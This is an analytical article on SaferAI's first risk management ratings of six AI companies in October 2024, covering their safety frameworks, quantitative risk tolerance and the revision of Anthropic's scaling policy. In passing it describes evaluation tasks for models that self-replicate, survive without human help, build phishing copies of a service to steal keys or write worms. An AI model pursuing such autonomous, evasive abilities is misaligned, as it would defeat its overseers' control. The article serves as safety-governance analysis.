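# SaferAI's first Risk Management Ratings of AI companies, October 2024

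## What SaferAI set out to grade in October 2024

On 2 October 2024 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published its first ratings, which graded how well six AI companies manage the risks of their models. The companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, which build the large general-purpose models behind chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. Grades ran from 0 to 5. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post by SaferAI staff on the forum LessWrong, defines 0 as nonexistent risk management and 5 as strong risk management. Anthropic scored highest, at 2.2, and xAI lowest, at 0.

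Risk management here means roughly what it means at a nuclear plant or an airline. People work out what could go wrong and how badly, decide how much risk they will accept, and take measures to stay under that limit. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME that nuclear power, biosafety and aviation deal with very different objects but follow very similar principles, some of which AI companies could adopt (Chow, 2024, *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*).

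SaferAI started in 2023 and helps write standards as well as rating companies. According to its page on Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects, it has worked on the code of practice for the EU's AI Act and in a task force on the G7's Hiroshima Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. SaferAI designed its grading to be compatible with both the Act and the Hiroshima Process, which is convenient for anyone who already has to follow those rules. It also means that SaferAI grades companies against ideas of good practice that it is trying to get into the rules. The Manifund page describes many of the staff as junior and says the more experienced people come mostly from related fields, such as aviation standards and risk management outside AI.

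Chow reported that SaferAI's main funders were Founders Pledge, a nonprofit from the tech world, and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The full list is not public. SaferAI has disclosed only that it has several institutional and private funders from the wider AI safety field, so anyone checking it for conflicts of interest can examine only the two named funders.

Chow also mentions that SaferAI belongs to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. The Department of Commerce, not the White House as Chow writes, created the consortium on 8 February 2024, as the law firm Mintz (2024) explains, and housed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Membership is not much of a distinction, since the consortium started with over 200 members. The list that NIST (2024) published includes SaferAI alongside members as different as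 the software company Salesforce and the technology department of the State of Kansas.

### Safety frameworks, and who had one

The ratings centred on safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on how they will test for and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), a team at SaferAI, describe the frameworks as outlines of how companies manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic defined "catastrophic" in its own framework as thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model.

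The reasoning behind these documents is that a company does not know what its next model will be able to do, and safeguards strict enough for a very dangerous model would be wasted on a harmless one. So the company writes down in advance which abilities would worry it, tests new models for them at set intervals, and promises stronger safeguards, or a halt, once a model has one of them.

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a company says stronger safeguards become necessary. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), for example, a model reaches the "high" level if it gives enough help for someone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to create a biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promised not to release any model that still scored "high" with safeguards in place, though it could keep developing it. At "critical", the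 next level up, it would also have to stop development.

Red teaming is the deliberate attempt to find a model's flaws and dangerous uses. For example, a biosecurity expert might spend days trying to get a chatbot to supply the pathogen-making steps that textbooks leave out. In its first framework, Anthropic (2023) made the release of more dangerous models conditional on experts having tried hard to get catastrophic help from the model and failed. The company distinguished this from a promise merely to carry out red teaming, which a developer can keep whatever the tests find.

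By October 2024 three of the six companies had a framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, had compared the frameworks that summer in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). All three covered biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves without human help, and the automation of AI research, and all three set conditions for halting development and deployment. They differed in how far along they were and in how much they specified.

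Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came first and took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic modelled on the levels that US laboratories use for handling dangerous pathogens. Anthropic put its then-current model, Claude 2, at level 2, which covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A model reaches level 3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeds half the time on tasks that test whether it could acquire resources and survive on its own. Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more capable models whenever its safety measures fell behind. It compared the approach to building an aeroplane in flight, and left level 4 undefined, promising to define it before training any level 3 model.

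OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. It tracks four categories of risk (cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy), each on a scale from "low" to "critical". Some definitions are fairly concrete. For instance, a model is a "medium" cyber risk if it more than doubles attackers' speed at key tasks. But OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to keep revising them.

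Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, are the minimum capabilities a model would need to play a part in severe harm. The company planned "early warning" tests to flag a model before it reached one. The framework was the least settled of the three. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, called it exploratory and aimed to have it fully in place by early 2025, so SaferAI graded it before the company had finished implementing it.

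Meta, Mistral AI and xAI had published nothing comparable, though Meta had published other safety work. METR cites Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 models for evidence about biological weapons, and a set of tests from Meta that measure how well models can attack computer systems. Results like these show what a model can do today. A safety framework is supposed to add what the company will do if the next result is worse, and none of the three companies had published that.

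### The promise made in Seoul

All six companies had by then promised to publish a framework. On 21 May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary undertakings by sixteen companies. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Anthropic, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI among them, and Google DeepMind signed as part of Google. SaferAI graded these six and left out the other ten, including Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai.

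Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France was to host in early 2025. Under the text preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company was to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and explain how it chose them. It was also to describe the safeguards that would keep risks below those thresholds and the steps it would take if a model reached a threshold. If no safeguards were enough, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

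The deadline was still months away when SaferAI published its grades, so Meta, Mistral AI and xAI had broken no promise by having no framework on 2 October. The grades recorded what was public on that date. Campos seems to have seen xAI's position this way, and expressed hope to Chow that the company would publish something within six months, after which SaferAI could update its grade. Meta and xAI are both among the twelve companies with a published framework in the March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In December 2025, METR's online tracker, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still listed Mistral AI as a signatory without one.

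The Seoul text is much weaker on who would check any of this. Companies were to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They were also to explain how outsiders, "if at all", take part in judging whether a framework is adequate, so a company could comply by saying that no outsiders do. Ben Garfinkel, the director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough, but someone would still have to read the frameworks and compare them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the agreement and said that regulation would have to accompany it.

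### Standing in for governments

Campos told Chow that the ratings were meant to "fill a hole" while governments did not make such assessments themselves. Days before the launch, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the AI industry in the state where Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have their headquarters. Chow cites the veto as an example of how slowly governments were putting rules in place. Everything SaferAI read in October 2024 was voluntary. California has since passed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, according to passages quoted in the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

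SaferAI also wanted policymakers, investors and businesses that build on the models to be able to use the grades, and hoped the companies would feel some pressure to do better. It criticised the three existing frameworks for making no explicit reference to the risk management literature that other industries had built up over decades, and for not defining the company's risk tolerance, the level of risk it declares acceptable.

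Campos suggested to Chow that better internal processes might, among other things, make models less biased and curb misinformation. That is possible, but the grades are a poor guide to either problem, because Anthropic explicitly left both out of its framework and dealt with them elsewhere, and the frameworks generally concern much rarer and more violent harms. A business choosing a chatbot for its customers would learn little from the ratings about how fairly the chatbot will treat them.

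SaferAI graded what the companies had published about their red teaming, their methods for identifying how a model could cause harm, and their safeguards. It did not test any models. The first version of Chow's article got this wrong, and TIME corrected it the same day to say that SaferAI's researchers had assessed red-teaming procedures but had done no red teaming themselves. xAI's 0 therefore does not show that Grok was the most dangerous of the six companies' models. Campos attributed the score to xAI having published barely anything about risk management.

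A company may also do more in private than it discloses. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, written by SaferAI staff, suggests that some developers might already be estimating risks in numbers internally but not disclosing this because numbers "seem unserious". A company can also publish a careful policy and then follow it badly. A grade for published practices cannot account for either case, but it has the advantage that outsiders can look up the same documents and dispute the result, which they could not do if the grade rested on private conversations.

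Published documents also change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a revised version of the framework, took effect on 15 October 2024, thirteen days after SaferAI released its grades. Anthropic's score of 2.2 therefore reflects the earlier version.

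## How SaferAI turned published documents into a score

SaferAI first described what good risk management at an AI company would look like. It turned that description into criteria scored from 0 to 5, then searched each company's publications for evidence that the company met them.

According to Stelling and colleagues, the first edition used all publicly available documents, including safety frameworks, research papers and system cards, which are the reports that companies release with a new model to describe its abilities and how they tested it. A company with no framework could still score points. But a system card describes what a company did once, with one model, and it is hard to know how much credit that deserves. Similarly, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 paper, but Stelling and colleagues note that this may have been an experiment the company later dropped. Using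 all documents also favours larger companies, because they publish more and so have more chances to score. For these reasons, SaferAI later assessed only the frameworks.

Each range of scores has a verbal label. Chow reported three labels, "very weak", "weak" and "moderate", and SaferAI reserved "strong" for grades above 4. The ranges may each be one point wide, with "moderate" running from 2 to 3, but this is a guess based on 0 counting as very weak and 2.2 as moderate. A grade of 2.2 is less than half marks, despite the label "moderate". SaferAI did not say in its announcement how much each criterion counted towards the overall grade, and referred readers to a separate methodology document.

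### What a company had to publish

The criteria covered risk identification, risk tolerance and analysis, and risk mitigation. SaferAI described each only briefly at the launch. Four months later, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gave a much fuller account. It is a good guide to what SaferAI was looking for, though SaferAI may not have applied exactly the same rules in October 2024.

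To score on risk identification, a company had to show that it searched for risks systematically. It should start with the risks in the published literature, and Campos and colleagues would let it leave one out only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. It should also do open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed yet. Campos and colleagues give the example of an analysis of biological risk that considers only what a model learned in training. If the model accepts very long inputs, the analysis might miss that it can also help by using knowledge from documents a user supplies.

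The company then had to turn these risks into risk scenarios detailed enough to estimate how likely and severe each one is. Nuclear engineers do this with event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and follows what could happen next, while a fault tree starts from the final failure and works back to its possible causes. For an AI model, one step in a scenario might be a criminal group using the model to find weaknesses in a company's software.

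SaferAI considered risk tolerance and analysis the most important part. For this part, a company had to state its risk tolerance, set capability thresholds and mitigation objectives to match, and explain why meeting the objectives would keep the risk within the tolerance. It also had to test its models regularly enough to catch one crossing a threshold. Campos and colleagues want tests both at fixed intervals and whenever the computing power used in training has grown by a set proportion. They also want testers to try as hard as a real attacker would to get dangerous help from the model, since weaker attempts could miss that it has crossed a threshold.

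Risk mitigation covered the safeguards themselves, and SaferAI wanted evidence that they were good enough to meet the mitigation objectives. It divided them into:

- deployment measures, which limit what people can do with a released model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs or checks on who the customers are;
- containment measures, which control who can get at the model, such as isolated storage and programmes against insider threats;
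- assurance properties, which are features of a model that give good reason to think it will not cause harm even though it could.

Assurance properties become necessary once a model is so capable that tests can no longer show it to be harmless. Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that no one had yet demonstrated a method that gives strong guarantees for large language models, so they asked only for a credible plan to develop one, with its assumptions spelled out. It is unclear how many points such a plan would have earned in October 2024.

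### Putting a number on acceptable risk

The companies with frameworks already had something like the pairs SaferAI wanted. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes Anthropic's older policy as pairing capability levels with safeguards. But no company had said how much risk it would accept.

SaferAI's staff say they kept running into the same conversation. One person argues that the safeguards Anthropic requires at its level 3 are too weak for a level 3 model, because a particular attack could kill more than a million people. The other thinks the chance of that is about 5%, and finds this acceptable because it would be hard to get much lower and holding back has risks too. They agree about what the model can do but disagree about how likely the attack is and how much risk is acceptable. Further tests of the model's abilities would not settle how much risk to accept.

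SaferAI wanted each company to declare a quantitative risk tolerance, meaning a probability multiplied by a severity. Campos and colleagues add that the tolerance should apply to a period of time, such as a year.

The numbers in that conversation can illustrate such a tolerance, though they are not an estimate of any real model's risk. A 5% chance of a million deaths amounts to 50,000 expected deaths (0.05 × 1,000,000). If the company had declared a tolerance of 10 expected deaths, the probability would have to fall to 10 in a million, or 0.001%, a 5,000-fold cut.

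A risk scenario shows where such a cut could come from. In this example, which again uses invented figures, the 5% is the product of four probabilities, one for each step in the scenario. Each assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | With current safeguards | With safeguards that meet the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| A group tries to use the model for an attack | 50% | 50% |
| The safeguards fail to stop the group | 50% | 0.01% |
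| The model's help is enough to produce a working weapon | 40% | 40% |
| The weapon kills a million people | 50% | 50% |
| All four steps | 5% | 0.001% |

The company has little influence over the first and last steps. If it relies on safeguards alone, they must fail no more than once in 10,000 attempts, and that failure rate becomes the mitigation objective. The corresponding capability threshold is the level at which the model's help would be enough 40% of the time. A weaker model, whose help would be enough only 0.4% of the time, would need safeguards that fail no more than once in 100 attempts.

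Campos and colleagues write that choosing any two of the risk tolerance, the capability threshold and the mitigation objective fixes the third. They note that developers have few safeguards against the worst risks, so in practice a developer can mainly vary how capable it makes the model. They say a developer that cannot meet the mitigation objective must pause development until it can.

The same paper gives a fictional example from cybersecurity. If a model solves 60% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must protect it to a specified security level to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which test results matter. A panel could say, for instance, which tasks a model would have to complete before it added ten percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software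 into a large American company.

Campos and colleagues define tolerance as probability times severity, but this example limits only the chance of $500 million in damage. A 0.9% yearly chance of losing $500 billion would satisfy that limit, although the expected loss would be $4.5 billion a year. A limit on expected losses has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't distinguish an unlikely catastrophe from frequent small harms with the same expected loss. Readers need to know which kind of limit a company has declared, and a company worried about catastrophes would probably want limits at several levels of severity.

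### Whether companies can meet the demand

SaferAI's main argument is that companies choose a risk tolerance whether or not they state it. Anthropic had said that its policy was meant to bring risks to society below acceptable levels. To conclude that a given set of safeguards achieves this, someone has to judge how likely a disaster is and what likelihood is acceptable. SaferAI suspected that companies were making these judgments with too few experts and too few scenarios, and that competition pushed their estimates down. If a company doesn't publish the reasoning behind a threshold, outsiders who think the threshold is too high can't challenge that reasoning.

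SaferAI also expected numerical risk estimates to help regulators. An official can set a risk tolerance once and keep it as the technology changes, while specific thresholds and safeguards quickly go out of date. People could also use the estimates to weigh AI's risks against its benefits and compare them with the risks of other industries.

SaferAI's favourite precedent is nuclear power. It argues that nuclear engineers' first estimates of accident probabilities were poor, but that producing them forced experts to make their methods public. Outsiders criticised the methods, the experts revised them with regulators, and over time the industry came to understand much better how reactors fail. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* also looks to nuclear energy and aviation for the building blocks of AI risk management, to avoid developing them from scratch.

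The precedent is a good argument for publishing rough estimates, but a weaker one for expecting companies to produce useful estimates on their own, because regulators took part in the process SaferAI describes. In October 2024, no regulator could send an AI company's estimate back for more work.

The most serious practical objection is that the data do not exist. Aviation authorities can count failures over many millions of flight hours, but there is no comparable record of AI-assisted attacks. SaferAI conceded much of this at the launch, saying there was little public work on risk modelling or on the baseline figures such estimates need. It had started a project on AI-enabled cyberattacks to fill part of the gap. Campos and colleagues admit that linking a test score to a level of risk is still difficult with current methods.

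The AI company Cohere later gave a similar reason for excluding some risks from its framework, including those from models that act or copy themselves without human control. It argued that research on the likelihood of these harms has "limited" methodological maturity. This is a fair description of the research but a poor reason to drop a risk, because a harm may be likely even if no one can yet estimate how likely. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists the lack of a stable scientific consensus among the field's difficulties, and attributes it to rapid technological change.

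A precise-looking number can mislead when data are scarce. If the experts' 40% estimate for the third step in the table above were wrong and the true figure were 4%, the safeguards could fail once in 1,000 attempts, instead of once in 10,000, and still meet the tolerance. One doubtful judgement would change the mitigation objective tenfold, and a real scenario would contain several. A company in a hurry could also choose whichever figure let it release the model.

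The reply is that leaving out the numbers does not remove the uncertainty. A company that sets a threshold by discussion alone relies on the same doubtful judgement about the third step, but outsiders can't see it. Publishing a range, such as 4% to 40%, would avoid much of the false precision and show people which step they disagree about. That seems right, and it suggests that an estimate is more useful for exposing a company's reasoning than for deciding whether to release a model.

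In aviation, the regulator decides how much risk is acceptable. Campos and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration, which requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours. They say regulators should in principle set the tolerance for AI too, through a democratically legitimate process. SaferAI was therefore marking companies down for not declaring a tolerance that it thinks they should not ultimately set. It argues that companies are setting the tolerance anyway until regulators act, and that they should at least do so openly and consult the public first.

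This leaves each company free to pick its own figure, and the results may be hard to compare. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, makes a similar complaint about the tiers organisations use to sort AI systems by how dangerous they are. It says the approaches differ so much, and are sometimes so incompatible, that it is difficult to see the overall risk or how much each developer adds to it. A declared tolerance also would not by itself account for benefits. The person in SaferAI's conversation who accepted a 5% chance of disaster did so partly because of the risks of holding back, which a limit on expected deaths would not take into account.

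Companies have since made some progress towards stating tolerances. Stelling and colleagues found in 2025 that none of twelve companies gave a tolerance as probability times severity, though some had put figures on severity alone. xAI referred to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Campos and colleagues suggest a short-term compromise in which a company describes the harm in words and puts a number only on its likelihood, such as no more than a 10% chance a year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This relaxes the wrong requirement, because companies would still have to give a probability, the number they have been least willing to provide.

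The six companies fell furthest short on risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that risk analysis for advanced AI may need methods that do not yet exist, whereas companies could copy governance practices from banks and airlines. A low score on tolerance alone therefore doesn't show whether a company was unwilling to do the work or nobody yet knew how to do it well.

### Fixed criteria, and no marks for governance

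SaferAI's method left less to expert judgement than a rubric published in September 2024, a few weeks before the first ratings, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The rubric grades safety frameworks from A to F, using seven criteria divided into 21 indicators. The centre proposed applying it through surveys, audits or Delphi studies, in which experts answer separately, see what the rest of the group thinks, and then revise their answers.

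Expert panels are much better than checklists at recognising bad thresholds. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that even their later, more detailed method mostly records whether a company has committed to a process, so a company can earn points for capability thresholds set too high to catch anything dangerous. A checklist also misses good ideas its designers did not think of. SaferAI built its criteria from its own account of risk management, so a company that handled risk well in some other way might score badly.

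A company graded on fixed criteria knows what it has to do to get a better grade. Stelling and colleagues object that broad qualities such as "robustness", which appears in the centre's rubric, don't specify which practices would satisfy them. Fixed criteria also make it easier for an outsider to challenge a particular score, provided the grader publishes its reasons. Graders still have to use judgement, as Stelling and colleagues found when deciding whether companies had addressed a point "partially" or "moderately". Fixed criteria were probably more practical for a small organisation that wanted to grade six companies and update the results. But panels are also feasible, as the Future of Life Institute showed with its *AI Safety Index* (2024), which was published two months after SaferAI's grades and relied on an independent group of reviewers.

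SaferAI also chose to leave out internal governance, which means who makes decisions about risk in a company and who can overrule them. It reasoned that governance affects everything else it measured. A company with a strong, independent risk team will probably also do better red teaming and set better thresholds, so giving points for both the team and its work could count the same strength twice. SaferAI said from the start that governance mattered and that it wanted to add it in the next version.

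Double counting is less of a worry here because SaferAI graded companies' published promises rather than how well they actually manage risk, and good governance makes a company more likely to keep those promises under commercial pressure. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute judged that companies without independent oversight could not resist profit-driven incentives to cut corners on safety, although they found Anthropic's governance structure and OpenAI's original one promising.

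Campos and colleagues added governance as a fourth part of the framework in February 2025. They want a named manager to own each risk, and a senior risk officer who can challenge those managers but does not make the risk decisions. They also call for board oversight and auditors independent of the teams they check. They warn that without regular independent checks, risk management can quickly become "purely performative", a problem that no criterion in the first edition would have detected.

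## The six grades and the reasons for them

Anthropic was the only company SaferAI graded above "weak". Chow reported exact scores for the highest-rated company, Anthropic, and the lowest, xAI, but only grade bands for the other four. SaferAI's ratings website once carried the full breakdown but now shows later editions. The order of companies within a band in this table is not a ranking.

| Company | Score out of 5 | Grade band | Safety framework on 2 October 2024 |
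|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2 | moderate | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 1.0 |
| OpenAI | not reported | weak | Preparedness Framework (Beta) |
| Google DeepMind | not reported | weak | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Meta | not reported | very weak | none |
| Mistral AI | not reported | very weak | none |
| xAI | 0 | very weak | none |

Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind scored twice as high as Meta in this edition. If each grade band was one point wide, Google DeepMind scored between 1 and 2, so Meta scored between 0.5 and 1 despite having no safety framework.

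The three companies with a framework scored higher than the three without one. Campos explained xAI's score to Chow, and SaferAI's announcement named a failing that all six companies shared. Comparing the companies' documents with SaferAI's criteria gives a fair idea of the other reasons, but not of how many points each was worth.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic probably came first because it had made more written commitments. It promised to test for dangerous abilities every three months, and also each time a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power needed to reach the same performance without improvements in training methods. SaferAI wanted companies to schedule tests by both time and compute. Anthropic also aimed to make its tests trigger early, with a sixfold margin in effective compute, so that a model's effective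 compute could grow fourfold between tests without the model reaching the real capability threshold.

Anthropic was fairly specific about safeguards too. It described how it would protect a level 3 model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Before releasing such a model, it expected world-class experts to spend at least "many dozens of hours" red teaming each dangerous topic. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford to pause training.

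Anthropic was much less specific about risk. It planned to estimate how likely and how severe each type of attack was, then work out which new abilities would push the risk "past an unacceptable threshold". It did not say where that threshold was and had not yet published the estimates.

OpenAI scored each category of risk before and after safeguards. It promised not to release a model that still scored "high" after safeguards, which works like a mitigation objective because the safeguards have to bring the model down to "medium". OpenAI also promised to keep looking for kinds of catastrophic risk that nobody had listed, as SaferAI's criteria for risk identification require. But it attached no probabilities to its labels, so outsiders could not tell how much risk it would accept from a "medium" model. It is less clear why OpenAI finished below Anthropic, but one possible reason is that it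 presented its framework as a beta version with speculative thresholds.

Google DeepMind was placed in the same band, although it called its framework exploratory and had not finished putting it into practice. This looks a little generous. SaferAI may have given little weight to whether a company had started following its plan, which would fit a method based on published documents. Google DeepMind may also have benefited from its research papers, which counted in the first edition.

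### Meta, Mistral AI and xAI

Meta had published safety tests with its Llama 3 models, but it had set no capability thresholds or mitigation objectives. Mistral AI had no framework either.

Both companies also let anyone download the weights of many of their models, which probably made it harder to earn points for risk mitigation. A company can't contain a model after releasing its weights, and users can remove the model's safeguards by training it further. Anthropic acknowledged in version 1.0 of its policy that a level 3 model might be unable to pass red teaming if the developer released the weights.

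xAI got 0 because it had published almost nothing about risk management. Campos told Chow that he hoped the score was "transitory" and that xAI would turn its attention to risk now that its Grok 2 model was competing with ChatGPT.

### The failing all six shared

No company had declared a quantitative risk tolerance, which requires both a severity and a probability. Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe gave a severity, but the company did not give a probability.

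Anthropic promised not to deploy a level 3 model until thorough red teaming "finds no risk of catastrophe". Taken literally, this means tolerating no risk, but red teaming can't establish that a risk is zero. Anthropic conceded in the same document that it was not yet possible to determine the true upper limit of what a model can do.

### Anthropic's new policy and its lower grade

SaferAI cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 on 23 October 2024, three weeks after first grading the company. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had taken effect on 15 October. The cut moved Anthropic from "moderate" to "weak", the same band as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which fits the guess that the boundary between the two bands is at 2.

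SaferAI had expected the policy to become more specific as the technology advanced. It complained that Anthropic had instead replaced exact thresholds and safeguards with general descriptions, and was asking outsiders to trust it to handle the details. These were some of the main changes:

| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.0 (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Model can act on its own | Passing 50% of tasks that take an expert 2–8 hours triggers level 3 safeguards | A similar level of ability triggers more testing and faster preparation |
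| Model can do AI research | No level 3 threshold | Automating an entry-level researcher's work, or roughly 1,000-fold effective scaling in a year, triggers at least level 3 security |
| Full round of tests | After fourfold growth in effective compute, and every three months | After fourfold growth, or six months of other improvements |
| Safety margin | Sixfold growth in effective compute | No fixed size |
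| Red teaming for level 3 | At least many dozens of hours per topic | No set number of hours |

SaferAI's main example was the autonomy threshold. SaferAI compared the old threshold, a 50% success rate, with the new one for AI research, and concluded that Anthropic no longer used quantitative benchmarks. It quoted both thresholds almost exactly, but they concern different abilities: the old one was about early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help, while the new one is about speeding up AI development.

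The new threshold also includes a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute within a single year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, by multiplying 4.2 for extra computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after training. Two years of growth at that rate would be 35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

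That number is hard to use. Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety policies, points out in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) that people can only infer effective compute from benchmark results, which are noisy. He adds that by the time anyone had observed 1,000-fold growth over the past year, progress would already be faster than that. Anthropic partly addressed this delay by also counting projected growth. For the other half of the threshold, automating a researcher's work, it planned to use "representative tasks" but did not list them.

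SaferAI also made the old threshold sound more exact than it was. Anthropic had listed five tasks, including building a fake copy of its own service to steal users' access keys and writing a worm that spreads to badly protected machines. Anthropic called these tasks "examples" and "placeholders" and said they would almost certainly change substantially. Outsiders knew that the pass mark was 50%, but not which tasks a future model would be tested on.

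Even careful readers disagreed about what the 50% meant. Stein-Perlman first accused Anthropic of misdescribing its own threshold, then withdrew the criticism after another reader concluded from the text that the 50% applied to a whole class of similarly difficult tasks, from which Anthropic had drawn five. Five tasks make a poor test. A model would need to pass three of them, and a model able to pass exactly half of all such tasks would pass fewer than three about half the time, if success on one task doesn't affect the others.

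SaferAI could have used a clearer example of Anthropic relaxing a commitment. In version 2.0, a model that can do a wide range of 2–8 hour software tasks no longer automatically triggers level 3 safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the old trigger to have some threshold in place while it learned more, and that it now believed such abilities did not require level 3. It may be right about that.

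### The security commitments

SaferAI's comparison of the security commitments has a similar flaw. SaferAI contrasted the "mandatory external reviews" in version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy with the "independent validation" in version 2.0, but the reviews are a level 2 measure and the validation is a level 3 measure. Anthropic kept the sentence about mandatory external reviews word for word in the level 2 section of version 2.0.

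The level 3 measures became more general. Anthropic's original measures included storing sensitive weights centrally, requiring more than one person to approve certain actions, and limiting how many queries each set of credentials could make. The new policy lists broader measures, such as strong access controls and monitoring. Its one new figure is Anthropic's estimate that roughly 5–10% of its employees would need to work on security and related areas.

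Anthropic also narrowed what level 3 security has to withstand. Version 1.0 required that even states be unable to steal the weights "without significant expense". Anthropic now excluded state programmes that specifically target the company and covered only those using broad, untargeted techniques. It argued that further testing should confirm that a level 3 model would not meaningfully increase such attackers' ability to do harm. The new requirement is more precise than the old one but weaker, so it doesn't fit SaferAI's complaint that the policy had become vaguer.

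Stein-Perlman at first found the new security standard too vague. Another commenter replied that the new standard was clearer than the old one about which attackers Anthropic had to stop and how it would check its defences. Stein-Perlman came to agree, reasoning that nobody yet knew which measures would work best and that committing to particular ones would waste resources. But he added that a strong policy of this kind needs outside auditors.

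### Whether outsiders can still check

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes how the company broke its own rules in their first year. Anthropic finished one set of tests three days late, and the old policy did not make clear where to record changes to the placeholder tasks. Some tests also left out standard techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, and so may have slightly underestimated the model's abilities. Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than a minimal risk. It concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better way of tracking whether it followed them.

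The new policy's changelog gives further reasons. Testing every three months had pushed teams to test often instead of improving the tests. The most accurate tests changed too quickly for the board to approve each one in advance, and Anthropic thought the science was too immature to set an exact safety margin.

These are good reasons to change rules written a year earlier. But the late tests also support SaferAI, because Anthropic could count them as a lapse only by comparing them with a fixed deadline. The new deadline is looser. Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether six months of improvements had built up, and to run the full tests if they had. Stein-Perlman noted that it could check after five and a half months, check again two months later, and so go more than seven months without full tests. An Anthropic employee read the policy as already requiring full tests at least every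 six months. Both sides probably had the same intention, but an outsider trying to hold the company to it would have to argue about what "routinely" means.

Other changes helped outsiders. Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its reports on a model's abilities and safeguards when it released the model, and to periodically disclose problems in carrying out the policy. It would also pay for a third-party review about once a year, but the review would cover only whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, so a wrong decision could still pass. Anthropic kept its list of specific worrying abilities in biology, chemistry and related fields confidential, although it planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes.

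Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a model is safely below a threshold. They must inform the board before releasing it, but they don't need anyone outside the company to agree. Stein-Perlman thought this too weak for a policy that leaves so much to judgment, and wanted strong third-party audits. An Anthropic employee answered that no outside organisation could yet carry them out. A METR employee, replying under Stein-Perlman's post, accepted that METR had limited capacity but said companies' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle.

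SaferAI was right that version 2.0 gave outsiders fewer fixed rules to check Anthropic against, but it overstated how many they had before. Under the new policy, outsiders have to trust the company's judgment more, and Anthropic did not add enough outside scrutiny to make up for that.

### A grade for specific promises

SaferAI lowered Anthropic's grade because the company had changed a document. There is no sign that its models became more dangerous, or its actual safeguards worse, between 2 and 23 October. SaferAI gives points for specific public commitments, so a company loses points when it withdraws one, even if the commitment was arbitrary. A company that had never made the commitment would have had no points to lose. This could discourage companies from publishing figures that they might need to revise, or encourage them to keep bad ones.

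Still, if SaferAI had ignored the change, a company could take credit for a strict promise and then drop it just as it began to matter. In September 2023, Anthropic called its level 3 commitments "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant "in the next year or two". It loosened some of them thirteen months later. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, which Williams and Freund describe as the most significant update yet.

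## How the grades were received and what later editions changed

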